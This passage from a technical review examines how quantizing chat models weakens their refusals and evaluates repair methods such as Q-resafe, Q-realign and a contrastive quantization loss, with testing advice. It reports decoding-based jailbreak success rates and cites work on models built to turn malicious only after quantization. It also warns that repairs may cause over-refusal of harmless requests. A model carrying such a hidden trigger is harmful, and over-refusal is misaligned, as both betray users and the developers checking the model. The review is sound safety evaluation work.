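| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8 | 29.2 | 30.3 |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1 | 35.9 | 38.2 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2 | 34.1 | 35.0 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1 | 39.1 | 42.4 |

(Top-k and top-p restrict the model to its most probable next tokens.) On average, 4-bit AWQ raised the rate by about 12 points, a real loss of resistance but much smaller than 42 points. The 8-bit version raised it by 10 points, even though 8-bit builds in other audits behaved almost like their originals. Rounding error is far smaller at 8 bits, yet the two increases were similar, so a difference in software or prompt format may explain part of both.

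### Repairing a quantized model with Q-resafe

Q-resafe's repair uses the original model as a teacher. For each prompt, the original and the quantized model both write a reply. Direct preference optimization, a common training method, then makes the original's reply y⁺ more likely relative to the quantized model's reply y⁻. If p₀ is the probability of a reply before the repair and p its probability afterward, the loss is

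−log σ(β log[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − β log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)])

where σ is the logistic function and β controls how far the model may move. Nobody has to label the replies, but the method assumes that the original's reply is always the better one.

To limit side effects, Q-resafe updates only the weights that score highest on |weight × gradient|, an estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. It recalculates the scores during training. By default it updates the top 60%, so it does not isolate a small set of safety weights.

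Preference training provides most of the safety benefit. For a QLoRA build of Llama, ordinary preference training and Q-resafe both reduced the attack success rate to 2.4%, but Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU-hours instead of 3.8. In a separate test, updating only the top 20% of weights took half an hour and left the rate at 13.9%. The paper describes the benign set as ten conversations in one place and as one pass through a much larger dataset in another, so it is unclear how much training these times include.

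For AWQ, the researchers repaired the models without preference training, by keeping the high-scoring weights at 16 bits and quantizing the rest. This brought the average rate under the decoding attack to 25.0%, close to the original's 24.6%. The repaired models also scored well on two tests of general helpfulness. But these tests don't measure over-refusal, and the experiments don't include an attack designed against the repaired model, such as a new search for adversarial suffixes.

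### A contrastive loss for quantization

Alignment-Aware Quantization, the method of Wee and colleagues, changes the objective and keeps ordinary calibration text. It uses the fact that a layer's output WX equals (WT)(T⁻¹X) for any invertible matrix T. The two forms are identical before rounding but not afterward, so a good T makes the numbers easier to round. Earlier methods choose T to keep the outputs close to the original's. Wee and colleagues choose it with a loss that also involves the pretrained model, from before chat and safety training:

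loss = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − 0.75 × KL(pretrained ‖ quantized)

The loss has two terms based on KL divergence, which measures how much one set of next-token probabilities differs from another. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability, and the second covers the 500 whose probabilities differ most between the chat and pretrained models. Minimizing the loss makes the quantized model's predictions more like the chat model's and less like the pretrained model's. GPTQ then rounds the transformed weights.

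Wee and colleagues tested the method, which adds the push term to OSTQuant, with 4-bit weights and activations. The table shows percent accuracy on SafetyBench and on 11 general tests.

| Model | SafetyBench, original | SafetyBench, OSTQuant | SafetyBench, new loss | General, OSTQuant | General, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
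| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 57.1 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 62.9 |

Llama 3.1 shows the largest improvement, but this may partly reflect the choice of settings. With other weights on the push term, from 0.1 to 1, the same model scored between 58.1% and 59.0%, which is still higher than OSTQuant's score.

SafetyBench is also a poor test of refusal, as Kharinaev and colleagues found when they removed Llama's refusal direction. Wee and colleagues also tested Qwen2 7B on AdvBench requests, and their method had the best combination of a low attack success rate and a high SafetyBench score. The AdvBench test is more relevant, but it covers one model and one set of blunt requests.

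The loss could also make a model refuse more than the original. Suppose the only possible replies begin with "Sorry" or "Sure". The chat model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the pretrained model gives them 10% and 90%. Apart from a constant, the loss is then

−0.825 log p(Sorry) + 0.575 log p(Sure)

This loss keeps falling as the probability of "Sure" approaches zero, well below the chat model's 10%. Wee and colleagues argue that a full-vocabulary version with equal weight on both terms is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly, but this example contradicts that. In their experiments, the full-vocabulary version raised perplexity to about 69,000. Restricting the push term to 500 tokens prevented this collapse. T also limits how far the model can move, because it can only change the rounding error. Wee and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

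The method took about 26 minutes to quantize Llama 2 7B on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and the finished model runs at the same speed. It requires the pretrained model as well as the chat model. Wee and colleagues have not tested it with only the weights quantized, which is the usual format on personal computers.

### Keeping critical weights at 16 bits

Critical weight protection leaves the rounding method alone and exempts some weights from it. For each weight, it calculates the average squared gradient of the loss on safety data and on general data, then computes

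safety score = safety sensitivity − β × general sensitivity

It adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the highest-scoring 60% of weights at 16 bits, and quantizes the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The safety data are 128 AdvBench examples, and the general data for this score are ordinary instructions. Unlike H, the gradient reflects how an error affects the model's predictions.

The protected Llama 3.1 8B was much safer than the 16-bit original in some languages. In Korean, 15.2% of the original's replies were safe, compared with 9.6% with AWQ and 66.1% with protection. In Arabic, the shares were 31.9%, 24.7% and 89.1%. Preserving weights can't by itself make a model safer than the original, so the errors in the other 40% of weights must have changed the model's behavior. The model may have become more reluctant to answer in general, but testing this would require harmless requests in Korean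 and Arabic. A test of general helpfulness found little change, but it doesn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Protecting weights also takes a lot of memory. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, not counting the memory needed to record which weights are protected. That is more than an 8-bit model needs, and 8-bit models mostly keep their refusals without special treatment. Protecting only 20% lowers the average to 6.4 bits. At that setting, Llama gave harmful answers to 4.8% of one set of English requests and 6.7% of another, compared with 6.1% and 9.7% for the original. Its SafetyBench accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

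At every share tested, choosing weights with Q-resafe's score gave fewer harmful answers on the first set but more on the second, so neither score was clearly better. A useful control would keep the same number of randomly chosen weights at 16 bits. If refusal survived equally well, the extra precision would explain the benefit, and the scores would be unnecessary. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test advanced or adaptive jailbreaks.

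### Restoring refusals during quantization

Developers often fine-tune a chat model for a particular task, which can weaken its refusals even before compression. Q-realign, by Tan and colleagues, uses the quantization step to restore them.

They first train a linear probe for each layer of the original, safe model to separate activations on malicious and benign prompts. They then quantize the fine-tuned model and learn the rounding scales and limits from 50 benign and 150 malicious prompts. On benign prompts, the loss is the usual output error. On malicious prompts, it is

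log(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the layer's activation in the quantized model, and w and b come from the probe. This loss is small when the activation lies far on the malicious side of the probe's boundary. The method thus tries to restore the distinction that the safe model made, and relies on the later layers to turn it into a refusal.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples. Quantizing them to 8 bits with Q-realign reduced the share of harmful answers from 44.2% to 8.7% in Llama 2 7B Chat, from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5 7B. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, 13.6% of Llama's answers were harmful, and its accuracy was 45.4%, about 3 points below the fine-tuned model's. With activations also at 4 bits, the harmful share fell to 2.9%, but this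 is weak evidence of safety because accuracy also fell, to 28.4%.

Q-realign repairs a 7-billion-weight model in about 40 minutes on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and an earlier test on a slower card used 7 gigabytes of memory. But the results come from models that fine-tuning had already damaged, so they don't show how well Q-realign prevents damage from quantization. The harmful-answer scores also come from plain AdvBench requests, without jailbreaks. Over-refusal is a particular concern because a harmless question about killing a Python process might fall on the malicious side of the probe's boundary, and the loss on malicious prompts strengthens whatever response is on that side.

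### Comparing a build with its original

The finished build still needs testing with any of these methods, because the original model's safety results may not carry over. Wee and colleagues cite work by Egashira and colleagues (2024) showing that an attacker can make a model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes malicious once someone quantizes it. They also cite a study in which models that had apparently unlearned sensitive information recovered up to 83% of it after quantization.

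The developer should run the original and the build in the same software, with the same chat template, decoding settings, reply limit and handling of activations. In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that approximating activations to save computation, for instance by rounding them, consistently reduced safety across ten models. They propose a defense, QuadA, for this kind of error. A quick check of perplexity and a few ordinary conversations will catch builds that are simply broken.

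The test prompts should include blunt harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in every language users will write in. None of them should come from the calibration set. If the developer used AdvBench requests for calibration, for example, the test needs harmful requests from another source. If the build has been repaired, searching for new jailbreaks against the repaired build itself is also worthwhile.

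Over-refusal should be measured separately from lost refusals. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, the 4-bit Llama 3.2 1B refused harmful requests at almost the same rate as the original but refused 5.2 percentage points more of the harmless ones. Kadadekar's definition of a hidden danger uses only quality and lost refusals, so it would miss this change. XSTest results should include separate refusal rates for safe and unsafe prompts, because an average over both would hide whether the compressed model had become worse at telling them apart.

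Comparing replies prompt by prompt makes the test more sensitive, but it should count changes in both directions. If 15% of the labels change between the original and the build, detecting a shift of 5 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 470 prompts. Xu and colleagues built a test set with only 19 direct harmful requests, so one changed reply moves the rate by more than 5 points. They also used all 520 AdvBench requests. An 8-bit build provides a baseline for the number of changed labels.

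At least two people should label a sample of the replies, especially replies where the automatic judge's verdict changed, without knowing which model wrote them. Kaya was the only labeler but released every label with its prompt number, so others can check which prompts' labels changed and in which direction.

A developer who only wants to approve one build can test that exact file. Comparing calibration sets or repair methods requires several builds of each, because individual builds vary so much. The comparison should also hold memory constant. A repaired build that averages 11 bits per weight should be compared with a plain 8-bit build, which is smaller and may already refuse as well as the original model.
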